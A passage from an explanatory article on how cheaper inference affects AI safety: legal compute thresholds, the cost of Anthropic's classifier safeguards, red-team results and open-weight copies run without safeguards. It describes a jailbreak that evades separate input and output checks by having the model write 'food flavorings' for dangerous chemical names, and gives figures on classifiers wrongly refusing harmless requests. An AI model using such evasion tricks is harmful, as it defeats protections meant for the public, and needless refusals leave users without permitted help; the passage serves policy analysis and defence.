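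Regulators could add a lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference, but Ord notes that this would make the rules less clear. They could also judge a model by what it can do with a large inference budget. Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and the EU's code of practice tells developers to account for inference. According to Ord, SB 53 as passed doesn't allow a switch to capability thresholds.

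Companies' own frameworks can cover models that the law misses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal compliance, relies on the legal compute thresholds, but the company's Preparedness Framework does not, so it can apply to models below those thresholds. However, OpenAI can change its own policy more easily than a legislature can change a law.

### What safeguards add to the bill

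Classifiers, which are models that check other models' inputs and outputs for dangerous content, also use computation. If they were expensive, a company competing on price might be tempted to weaken them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the cost of three versions:

| System | Extra computation | Effect on refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 23.7% | Up by 0.38 percentage points |
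| Classifier that reads both sides of the exchange | 50% | – |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | About 1% | 0.05% refused |

The first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It checked inputs and outputs separately, so an attacker could have the model write "food flavorings" in place of the names of dangerous chemicals. Checking the two together cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but doubled the extra cost.

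The newest version screens all traffic with a probe, a very cheap classifier that reuses the model's own internal calculations. Only suspicious exchanges go to the stronger classifier. If the probe costs a fraction a of the original computation, the stronger check costs b, and the probe passes on a share q of exchanges, then

extra cost = a + q × b

For example, if the probe were almost free and passed 2% of exchanges to a check that added 50% to the cost of an exchange, the total added cost would be about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a 40-fold lower cost than running the exchange classifier on every exchange.

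These overheads would add $1.55, $3.28 and 7 cents to the $6.56 coding session on Claude Fable 5.2. If prices followed costs, a company that ran no classifier could undercut a rival with the first-generation system by 19%, about as much as Anthropic and OpenAI cut the prices of their top models in November 2026. It could undercut a rival with the newest system by only 1%. Customers on OpenRouter sent about 1.1% more tokens to a host whose price was 1% lower, so dropping the newest classifier would win very little business.

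Price competition therefore puts little pressure on this safeguard, but it may affect others more. Human review of suspicious accounts doesn't get cheaper when inference does. If a tenfold price cut brings ten times as much use, revenue stays the same but reviewers face ten times as many reports. Wrongly refusing harmless requests can also drive customers away. If a business makes 10,000 harmless requests a day, the first-generation system would wrongly refuse an extra 38 of them, and the newest would refuse about five more than without it.

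Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for every developer. The company argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said in July that this situation had not yet arisen.

Cheap inference also helps people attack safeguards. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts against the newest classifiers over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak (a method that works on many different requests). At 16 cents an attempt, the price of a short exchange on Fable 5.2, that many attempts would cost about $32,000, or $3,200 after a tenfold price cut. Tokens are only part of an attacker's cost, because automated attempts may be less effective than those of skilled testers and a provider can ban accounts that keep trying.

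Some jailbreaks make the model less useful. Certain methods reduced a model's score on the science questions in GPQA Diamond from 74% to as low as 32%. Other methods lowered performance less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find new ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

### Copies without safeguards

A classifier protects only the copies of a model that run with it. Someone who downloads or steals a model can run it without the classifier, which is also slightly cheaper. Even a free and perfect classifier would not prevent this. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry therefore ask developers to show that neither use of their products nor theft of their models would make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

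Based on the lags measured in 2026, it may take only four to seven months for an open-weight model to offer skills similar to those of a provider's model, without the provider's safeguards. Measures outside the model, such as software patches and DNA screening, must be ready by then to protect against attackers who can afford heavy inference. They can come later for attackers who must also wait for the price of inference to fall.

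Large open-weight models still need expensive hardware, so many users rent it from a cloud company. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies verify customers' identities, monitor suspicious activity and develop ways to shut down harmful models quickly. Ord points out that this plan is weakened because inference can run in many smaller data centres, while the largest training runs benefit from having their chips in one place. An attacker whom one company turns away can therefore look for another with weaker checks.
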